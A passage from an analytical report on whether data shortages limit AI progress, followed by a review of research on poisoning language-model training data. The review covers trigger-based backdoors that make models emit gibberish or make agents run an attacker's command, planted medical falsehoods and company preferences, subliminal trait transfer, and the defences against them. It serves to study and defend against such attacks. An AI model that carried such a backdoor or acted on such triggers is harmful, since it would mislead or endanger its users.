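Two DeepSeek models show how large the offset can be. V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1 on the index, and R1, released a month later, scored 139.7. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's pretrained model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The 6.6-point gain is more than a year's progress at the non-reasoning rate, and it took no new pretraining run. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, R1's reasoning training used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and the model generated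 trillions of tokens attempting to solve them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes that data explains most of the recent improvement. In the Dwarkesh Podcast piece *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The index supports that figure, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that a closed model first passed in March. Patel reasons that rivals can copy a leading model's data by collecting its answers through a public interface, but can't copy its developer's training tricks.

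The short lag is only weak evidence for this. Developers such as DeepSeek also publish many of their methods, so ideas can spread as quickly as data. If Patel is right, the steady trend means that developers have so far been able to buy and generate enough new data. The trend would then reflect the billions they spend on expert work and graded tasks more than an abundance of text.

An average over tests can also hide a data shortage in one field. Most tests use tasks that someone can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. AI progress could lag in a profession with few records and no clear answers without much effect on the index.

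### Why pretraining stopped growing after GPT-4.5

A shortage of text should affect pretraining first, and pretraining runs did stop growing for a time in 2025. Each main GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. Had GPT-5 followed that pattern, it would have used about 1e27 FLOP in pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5. In Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, analysts attribute the pause to a lack of chips and a new, cheaper way to improve models.

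GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI was alarmed to find it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from the previous autumn. But its score of 137.6 on the capabilities index was the highest of any non-reasoning model at the time. That was about two points above the trend line for such models, although the line was fitted partly to GPT-4.5. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Enlarging the pretraining run had helped, but less than reasoning training had.

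Rough numbers are enough to check the chip shortage. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. By another estimate, serving users took 44% of OpenAI's computation, which would have left about 280,000 GPUs for all other work, and so at most 80,000 for experiments during the run. A second calculation in the article, scaled up from the 25,000 older chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, suggests the run would have needed about 800,000 GPUs, more than the company owned.

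The old pattern of hundredfold jumps in training computation was also too fast to last. GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. If training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, it increases only 28- to 48-fold in that time. You considers a hundredfold jump every two years unrealistic, but one every three years perhaps feasible.

The economic explanation is that reasoning training offered gains similar to those of large pretraining runs for a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model in 2025 and could do so without waiting for new data centres. These inexpensive gains run out, and Epoch AI's researchers expected post-training could keep growing at its 2025 rate for little more than another year, after which large pretraining runs might become attractive again.

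The supply of text was probably not the binding limit on progress. Under the formula for compute-optimal training, a run of 1e27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, and the effective stock is 300 trillion to 400 trillion. But that is nearly four times the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. To reach it, a developer would have had to use lower-quality pages or repeat good ones, and either would have reduced the benefit of a larger run. With the same compute, a sparse model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters would have needed about 330 trillion tokens, close to the whole effective stock.

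The record of xAI's Grok 4 is similarly ambiguous. Transformer describes it as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet it scored 146.9 on the index in July 2025, below the 150 that GPT-5 scored a month later. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributes the lower score to weaker algorithms, but poorer data would have produced the same result.

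Chips and economics are therefore enough to explain the pause, and any contribution from data is unmeasured. The chip explanation should become weaker as new data centres open. OpenAI planned to have more than a million GPUs running by the end of 2025, so a run that needed 200,000 would use at most a fifth of them. The forecaster You did not expect a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. If developers have the chips by then and find that such runs bring little improvement, a shortage of good text becomes a more likely cause.

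### Epoch AI's outlook for 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI in 2025, extends current trends to 2030. If training computation keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest run of 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025 used. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 580 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore expects that developers could use up all public human text before 2030, but it does not expect data as a whole to run out.

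Images, video and audio are one possible substitute for text and could enlarge the public stock of training data tenfold or more. That would be enough for the projected run if training on images improves valuable skills as much as training on text does. Epoch AI is cautious about this because models still did worse than people on image questions that were simpler than the text questions the models could answer.

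The other substitute is synthetic data. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At that rate it would take 16 years to produce 580 trillion tokens, although output has presumably grown a great deal since. Much of this output answers routine requests, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to their value. Epoch AI puts more weight on synthetic data with checkable answers. It regards computation as a tighter limit than data because a developer with enough computation can produce some of the data it lacks.

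Epoch AI also expected datasets of human text to grow more slowly. Language-model datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens in April 2026 were 2.2 times Llama 3's total two years earlier, or growth of about 1.5-fold a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation, but two models are weak evidence, and closed developers with much larger training runs don't publish their dataset sizes.

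As general text becomes scarce, specialist data should gain value. Epoch AI's examples include hard problems with checkable answers and material about programming languages that have little public code. Facts that a model can look up with a search tool may be worth less.

In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI repeated its conclusion that every bottleneck it had examined could likely be overcome. For data, that depends on at least one of the two substitutes working well. A footnote in *AI in 2030* gives a reason for doubt: a model writes text like the text it learned from, and some important skills may lie outside that range. The forecast is therefore better supported for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check unfamiliar answers, than for work that only an experienced person can judge.

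### Davidson's case that AI can outgrow the shortage

Epoch AI's projection leaves out a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own development, though Epoch AI says it cannot rule this out. Davidson's essay for Forethought is about this possibility, which he calls a software intelligence explosion because the improvement comes from better software while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant.

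He divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up until AI matches people at AI research. He accepts that a shortage of data might delay this phase significantly. Code is abundant, but there is little data showing good judgement about which experiments to run, so developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for many parts of the job. The second phase is the explosion, and in the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

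Davidson says the second phase starts when a company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together they would achieve far more than either alone, perhaps the equivalent of ten times the research labour. If labour accounts for half of research progress and computation for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

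He doesn't expect the quantity of data to stop this, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. But he expects AI at this stage to learn less efficiently than people, and he sees two ways data could slow progress.

The first is a ceiling on the quality of human data. Much of the recent improvement in training data came from recording skills that human experts already had. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once a model surpasses the experts, it can no longer improve by copying them, and AI must create better examples than any it has seen. Davidson thinks AI can do this, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. A model can also think for a long time to produce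 a good solution, which can then be used to train its successor to find such solutions quickly, but this takes computation, which is scarce.

He calls the second a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be only a few write-ups of it. A model that learns inefficiently would need many varied examples, which AI would have to write. Developers could instead avoid promising, unfamiliar techniques, but that would also slow them down.

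His remedy for the tax is a learning method that needs far fewer examples. Human learning shows that this is possible, and thousands of AI researchers could search for such a method in parallel. He admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. Overall, he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Equal and growing handicaps

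Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because losing the supply of human data makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. In an example from a note to the Forethought essay, two steps that would have taken four months and one month each take 50% longer. They then take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much quicker than the first.

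The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the handicap stays the same. One column of the table has no handicap, and each step takes half as long as the one before. The other columns start with a 50% handicap, which multiplies the time by 1.5. That multiplier stays constant in the third column, grows by half at each step in the fourth (1.5, 2.25 and so on), and doubles at each step in the last (1.5, 3, 6, 12).

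| Step | No handicap (months) | Constant handicap (months) | Handicap grows by half (months) | Handicap doubles (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 18 |
| Total | 22.5 | 33.8 | 49.2 | 72 |

If a handicap grows by half at each step, progress is much slower but still accelerates somewhat. If the handicap doubles at each step, progress stops accelerating, and if it more than doubles, each step takes longer than the last.

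How much a handicap must grow to cancel the acceleration depends on how strong the acceleration was. Forecasters describe that strength with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency also lets the same hardware do twice as much AI research, so in a simple model each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long, and a handicap that grew by only 12% per doubling would cancel the acceleration.

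The handicap might grow as AI moves further from anything people understand, because human experts could check less of its work. It might shrink if AI found a more efficient way to learn, which would eliminate the paradigm tax. Davidson also considers that data quality may have been getting gradually harder to improve as it nears the human ceiling. Past trends would then already include the slowdown, and progress could speed up more than expected once AI was past the ceiling, though he thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely.

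A more serious difficulty is that the estimate of r may be too high because of data. Davidson concedes that much of the measured progress in algorithms could be progress in data quality. If half of past progress came from capturing human skill in data, and AI could find no substitute for that source, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling would then take 59% longer than the one before, and there would be no explosion. Davidson answers that AI can keep improving data by making it from scratch at a higher but stable cost, though nobody has measured that cost.

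Davidson makes a similar concession about computation. Some algorithmic advances work better in larger training runs, and if progress were half as fast without growth in those runs, r would also halve. He says this could very plausibly block an explosion, but he classes it as a computing bottleneck. According to an automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one estimate that accounts for limited computation already puts r below 1. The post proposes experiments to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, which is the measurement most needed to assess Davidson's argument.

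### Reed's objection that the data does not exist

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that better learning methods would help much outside AI research. Reed argues that a model becomes good at what it can practise, and that most work leaves no record to practise on. Even a method that learned a thousand times more from each example would not help where there are no examples. The web is full of advice about running a company or negotiating, but it contains few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Programming is unusual because the written code is the work itself.

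Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing practice, because a system needs a way to recognize success at a task before it can judge a simulation of it. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic grading accepts on SWE-bench. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. An AI system improving itself in isolation might keep getting better at its own tests without becoming more useful.

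His most ambitious argument is that information about whether customers will like a product does not exist until someone offers it to them, because they reveal their preferences only by choosing. On this view, AI would have to learn most fields by working in them, at the speed of the real world. Reed told Transformer he expected such delays to stretch the process by several years.

In a later essay, Davidson replies to several of these points. Missing records can be created, because if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would capture more than 300 years of experience in that job. AI could learn skills specific to one position by following the person who does the job, as an apprentice would, though this would be slower. Researchers could develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as a video game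 or a government's computer system. Davidson points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games.

He takes the owners' reluctance to share data more seriously. An AI company could pay a business more than its expected future profits, or train a private version of the model that works only for that business. He accepts that distrust, employees' resistance and legal barriers could prevent such deals. He still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion, because firms that refused to share their data would lose to competitors that agreed.

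Davidson and Reed are partly answering different questions. Recordings of accountants could teach a model to do what accountants do now, which is enough for Davidson's forecast about jobs. They would not teach it to run a company better than anyone ever has, which is closer to what Reed means by superintelligence. Reed's argument is also weaker for AI research than for other fields, because a laboratory can test an idea on its own computers. An explosion in AI research followed by slow progress elsewhere would fit much of what both say.

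### Patel's comparison with people

Patel's doubts begin with how little data people need. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 165,000 times as many, and Dwarkesh Podcast gives a ratio of close to a million for the largest models. He also argues that the gap persists after pretraining, because teaching a model each new skill takes hundreds of experts to write examples and marking criteria, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

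A common reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us, but Patel thinks it more probably supplied the learning method than the knowledge. He points out that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes.

He also rejects the idea that larger models will close the gap, and the scaling law supports this. In a compute-optimal model, the size term is about 82% as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. Because the data term is B/D^0.28, the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel's figure is roughly 10, and both are far smaller than 165,000.

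This shows that people learn in a way the formula does not describe, but AI researchers, human or artificial, could still find a better method, and Davidson's forecast assumes that they will. Patel leaves open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could find one. Current models do have the weakness that both describe. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test how well models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle.

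Patel does not think the weakness will keep AI out of ordinary office work. A company can train a model once, at enormous expense, and then use it in billions of conversations, so even very wasteful training can be worth the money for common tasks. The weakness remains a problem in jobs that regularly produce unfamiliar situations. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

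## How few poisoned documents change a model?

Whether clean text dilutes poison, as the fifth premise in the case against a data limit holds, depends on what the attacker wants.

### Three aims

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, which only works with a trigger. They may also want to plant a falsehood or preference that misleads everyone who asks about the subject, or they could try to make the model worse at everything.

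Clean text counteracts some of these aims more than others. A backdoor should need the fewest poisoned documents, because if its trigger is a string that people never write, no clean document shows what should follow it. Many true claims about a vaccine counteract a false one, and the whole dataset counteracts an attempt to lower a model's general ability.

### Work before 2025

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could tamper with a large web dataset. They studied ten image datasets, most with captions. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each hold hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten. They warned the maintainers, and six of the datasets now include checks that a downloaded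 file matches the one originally catalogued.

That study showed that an attacker could get access to the training data, mostly for image models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested how poisoned data affects language models. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models ordinary post-training, first on demonstrations of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

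Three of the four behaviours tested outlasted post-training. Some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts that contained a trigger. This backdoor also lasted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Other models output the text of their prompts when a trigger was present. A third group was trained on a preference or a false fact, and one 7-billion-parameter model still produced the claim that California is larger than Texas. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when triggered, did not survive safety training.

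Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they could not tell whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of the data, large training runs would be fairly safe. DeepSeek's largest disclosed run used 33 trillion tokens, so the attacker would need 33 billion, as much text as 330,000 books.

### The experiment with 250 documents

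*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) varied the number of poisoned documents independently of the dataset's size. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

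The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers tested it on 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is high for gibberish. The text was noticeably worse when perplexity rose by 50 or more.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table shows their share of each dataset.

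| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not get weaker. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 poisoned documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, and raised that of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models by 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four model sizes.

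The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each run. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 of them.

### Why clean text does not dilute a backdoor

A model that only counted what follows each phrase would behave in much the same way. Suppose a trigger appears in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time. The model would estimate the chance of gibberish after the trigger as 250 out of 250, or 100%. Adding a billion documents without the trigger would not change this estimate. If the trigger were instead a common phrase that also appeared in a million ordinary documents, the estimate would be 250 out of 1,000,250, or about 0.025%. Clean text dilutes poison only when it contains the same phrase followed by something different.

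In real models, training on any text changes parameters that the backdoor also uses. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset this effect by learning from fewer examples.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a form of post-training, when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The formula they fitted to the results is:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

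Here n is the total number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. The formula predicts that an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach a success rate of 80%, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only three or four. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one should not be extended far beyond the range they tested.

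If 250 documents were still enough in a dataset of 33 trillion tokens, only about one token in 80 million would be poisoned. Nobody has tested this on a dataset that large, which is about 127 times the size of the largest in the experiment, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

The number 250 is also specific to the experiment. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In one test they used batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, and the model needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples. Concentrating the poison this way made it less efficient. But the number of batches needed was about the same whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training, so the amount of clean text again made little difference.

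Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty has been getting any material into a training dataset, not producing enough of it. That is plausible, but the result still means that developers cannot rely on a bigger dataset to protect them.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Training on clean text after the poisoning can weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned and clean samples, even though the backdoor had initially worked nearly 100% of the time with every mixture. In fine-tuning, a backdoor that Llama learned at the start almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

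Training directly against the behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In Pythia, this reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%.

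These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor survived post-training. The content of the training may explain both results. Ordinary post-training contains few examples that discourage gibberish after a strange string, so it doesn't remove that backdoor. Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor for complying with them failed. If so, a backdoor is most likely to last when developers never thought to train against its behaviour.

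Backdoors may also be more likely to persist in larger models. Souly and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) that found this, but Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining. The 72 models in the gibberish experiment had no post-training, so the experiment shows how little poison it takes to create a backdoor, but not whether users of a finished product would encounter it.

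### A more harmful behaviour

A backdoor in an AI agent could do more damage than one that makes a model produce gibberish, because agents act on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning to turn each model into a command-line agent.

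The study compared two triggers, a rare string that the agent would encounter in material it reads and a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
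| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than a single user would find it. On any one attempt, the largest agent produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. Results also varied a lot between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path.

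Post-training did little to remove the strongest backdoor. In the largest model, with the file path, it succeeded 92.0% of the time after the demonstrations and 92.7% at the end of post-training. This is good evidence that a harmful backdoor can persist from pretraining into a finished agent, though much larger models have not been tested.

This attack took far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset takes 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of the documents that Hu and colleagues used. When they added only 250 of these documents, the finished agents never produced the command at any of the three model sizes.

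These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so the run with 2,500 of them, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison with the earlier 250 documents. In that run, the largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. The gibberish backdoor had succeeded reliably with slightly fewer tokens, so the more harmful behaviour was much harder to plant.

These tests do not show whether the attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a dataset suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run, and the results vary too much between runs to reveal a trend.

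### Planted falsehoods and preferences

In the best-known test of planted falsehoods, Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation was enough to make models more likely to repeat medical errors (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, a little over twice the amount in the gibberish experiment.

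The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would not have known it was poisoned. Alber and colleagues also checked models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and caught about 92% of the harmful content. This method doesn't require knowing what the attacker planted, but it works only in fields where someone has compiled such a database.

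A planted preference is easier to study across several model sizes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so a little more than half the time.

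Graf and colleagues report the poison as a share of the data. Multiplying that share by the size of the dataset, about 40 tokens per parameter, gives the number of poisoned tokens. The table pairs models that trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens at very different shares. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in how often the model preferred the favoured company.

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Change after pretraining | Change after post-training |
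|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

After pretraining, the effect follows the number of poisoned tokens more closely than their share of the training data. The larger model trained on about 11 times as much clean text, yet the effect was almost the same. This extends the pattern found with gibberish to a behaviour that needs no trigger, though only in small models. The result is a little surprising, since ordinary text about the companies might be expected to counter the poison. The reason may be that the web contains few direct comparisons of the kind the test used.

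After post-training, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect of the heaviest poisoning, while the two largest models kept less than 15%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor was stronger in larger models at the end of training.

The model sizes in the two studies overlap only between roughly 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the studies measured different things. Post-training on ordinary conversations may weaken a model's opinion about aircraft makers, because many of those conversations call for balanced answers, without changing its response to a rare trigger. Neither result supports a general rule that larger models are safer or more vulnerable.

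### When the share does matter

Dilution does protect a model's general ability. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different poisoned shares and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. They used larger shares than studies of backdoors do, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

relative rise in perplexity = C × s^a

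Here s is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants for a given model at a given stage of training. Because the damage depends on the share, adding clean text reduces the damage, and the exponent a determines by how much.

In a simple theory, the exponent a would be 2. A well-trained model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise it. If poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to the poisoned share s, the loss rises in proportion to s². Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth.

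The measured exponents were not whole numbers, although Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth valley of this kind normally produces whole numbers. They suggest that rare but very informative examples cause the difference. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the effect of the poison but also loses some of this information. In their simplified model, balancing these two effects gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when data is limited and 2 − 2/q when it is plentiful, where a smaller q means more extreme examples.

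If q is 3, for example, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to about a quarter or a twentieth, respectively. Dilution still reduces the damage, but by less than the simple theory predicts. The exact exponents are less certain than the broad pattern, because the simplified model is a form of regression and applying it to language models requires an assumption about how they train.

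An attacker who wanted to make a large model worse at everything would therefore need to control a substantial part of its data. Backdoors are hard to notice partly because a few hundred documents are far too small a share of the data to affect a model's average performance.

### Detecting a backdoor

Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a poisoned model usually passes them. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Searching for the trigger at random is impractical, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token sequences.

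Souly and colleagues review several more systematic defences. A developer can flag improbable strings in a model's input, but ordinary text also contains odd strings, which causes false alarms. Developers can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's internal activity, or train a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones. Fine-tuning on clean examples can remove some backdoors but may fail in large models.

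The first of these methods fails against the file-path trigger because nothing about the input looks unusual. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually try to run a command. The developer can block the command, require a person to approve it, or confine the agent to an isolated system. Gibberish is also easy to spot in a model's output. A planted preference is harder to spot because one biased answer looks much like an ordinary opinion.

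Developers can also try to remove poisoned documents before training, but this is hard when an attack needs only a small, fixed number of them. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. If an attacker had planted 2,500, the same filter would have left 1,000, enough for it to work.

Rephrasing offers some protection as a side effect, but a model asked to rewrite a page faithfully will keep its false claims. Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

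### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Machine-written text can also pass traits to a model trained on it, even when nobody can see those traits by reading the text. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats and to write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student sometimes acquires the trait, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

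Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that any model could learn.

A short calculation shows why a shared origin could matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J × d, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. Training the student to imitate this output for one small step changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of Jᵀ × J × d. The overlap between that change and d is proportional to the squared length of J × d, so it cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher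 on any subject therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters, including those behind the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step.

Researchers dispute how widely this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the model's own. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains the results with GPT models, but Souly and colleagues thought the service very likely uses a method such as LoRA.

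Subliminal learning counts as poisoning only if someone gives the teacher the trait on purpose. But it would undermine a common safeguard for synthetic data, reading the text or searching it for suspicious words. The risk is greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of another version of the same model. It should be smaller in pretraining, where the student usually starts from random parameters and most of the rephrased text comes from an unrelated model.

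## Has poisoning held back any leading model?

Poisoning can make a model insecure without making it less capable, because planting a backdoor takes far less text than reducing capability. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor to make models output gibberish contained about 420,000 tokens. One per cent of a 30-trillion-token dataset is 300 billion tokens, about 700,000 times as much.

Even poisoning 1% of the training data might do little damage. If the poisoned text taught the model nothing, the developer would in effect have 1% less data, which would bring a shortage forward by about five days if demand for text doubles every year. Text that teaches errors should do more harm than text that teaches nothing. But when Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their training data, their largest model still matched a clean one on general tests. Their poison was meant to stay hidden until a trigger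 appeared, so this result is only a rough guide to what openly damaging text would do. An attacker would need 30 billion tokens to poison 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token dataset.

### Altered images

Artists were among the first to use poisoning tools widely. Glaze (2023) and Nightshade (2024) change an image in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. Glaze is meant to stop a model from copying an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage the model, for example by teaching it to draw the wrong animal when a user asks for a dog. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI.

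The study cites research in which fewer than 100 images poisoned with Nightshade corrupted the output of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, for a single prompt. So few images can be enough because they compete mainly with other pictures of the same subject, not with the whole dataset. The result does not mean that 100 images would make a generator worse at drawing everything.

Later research found that these protections weaken when developers adapt their training or process the images first. Artists also cannot strengthen the protection on a picture that a developer has already copied, while the developer can keep trying new countermeasures. The download count therefore reflects how many people wanted to resist AI training but doesn't measure the damage they did.

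### Traps for crawlers

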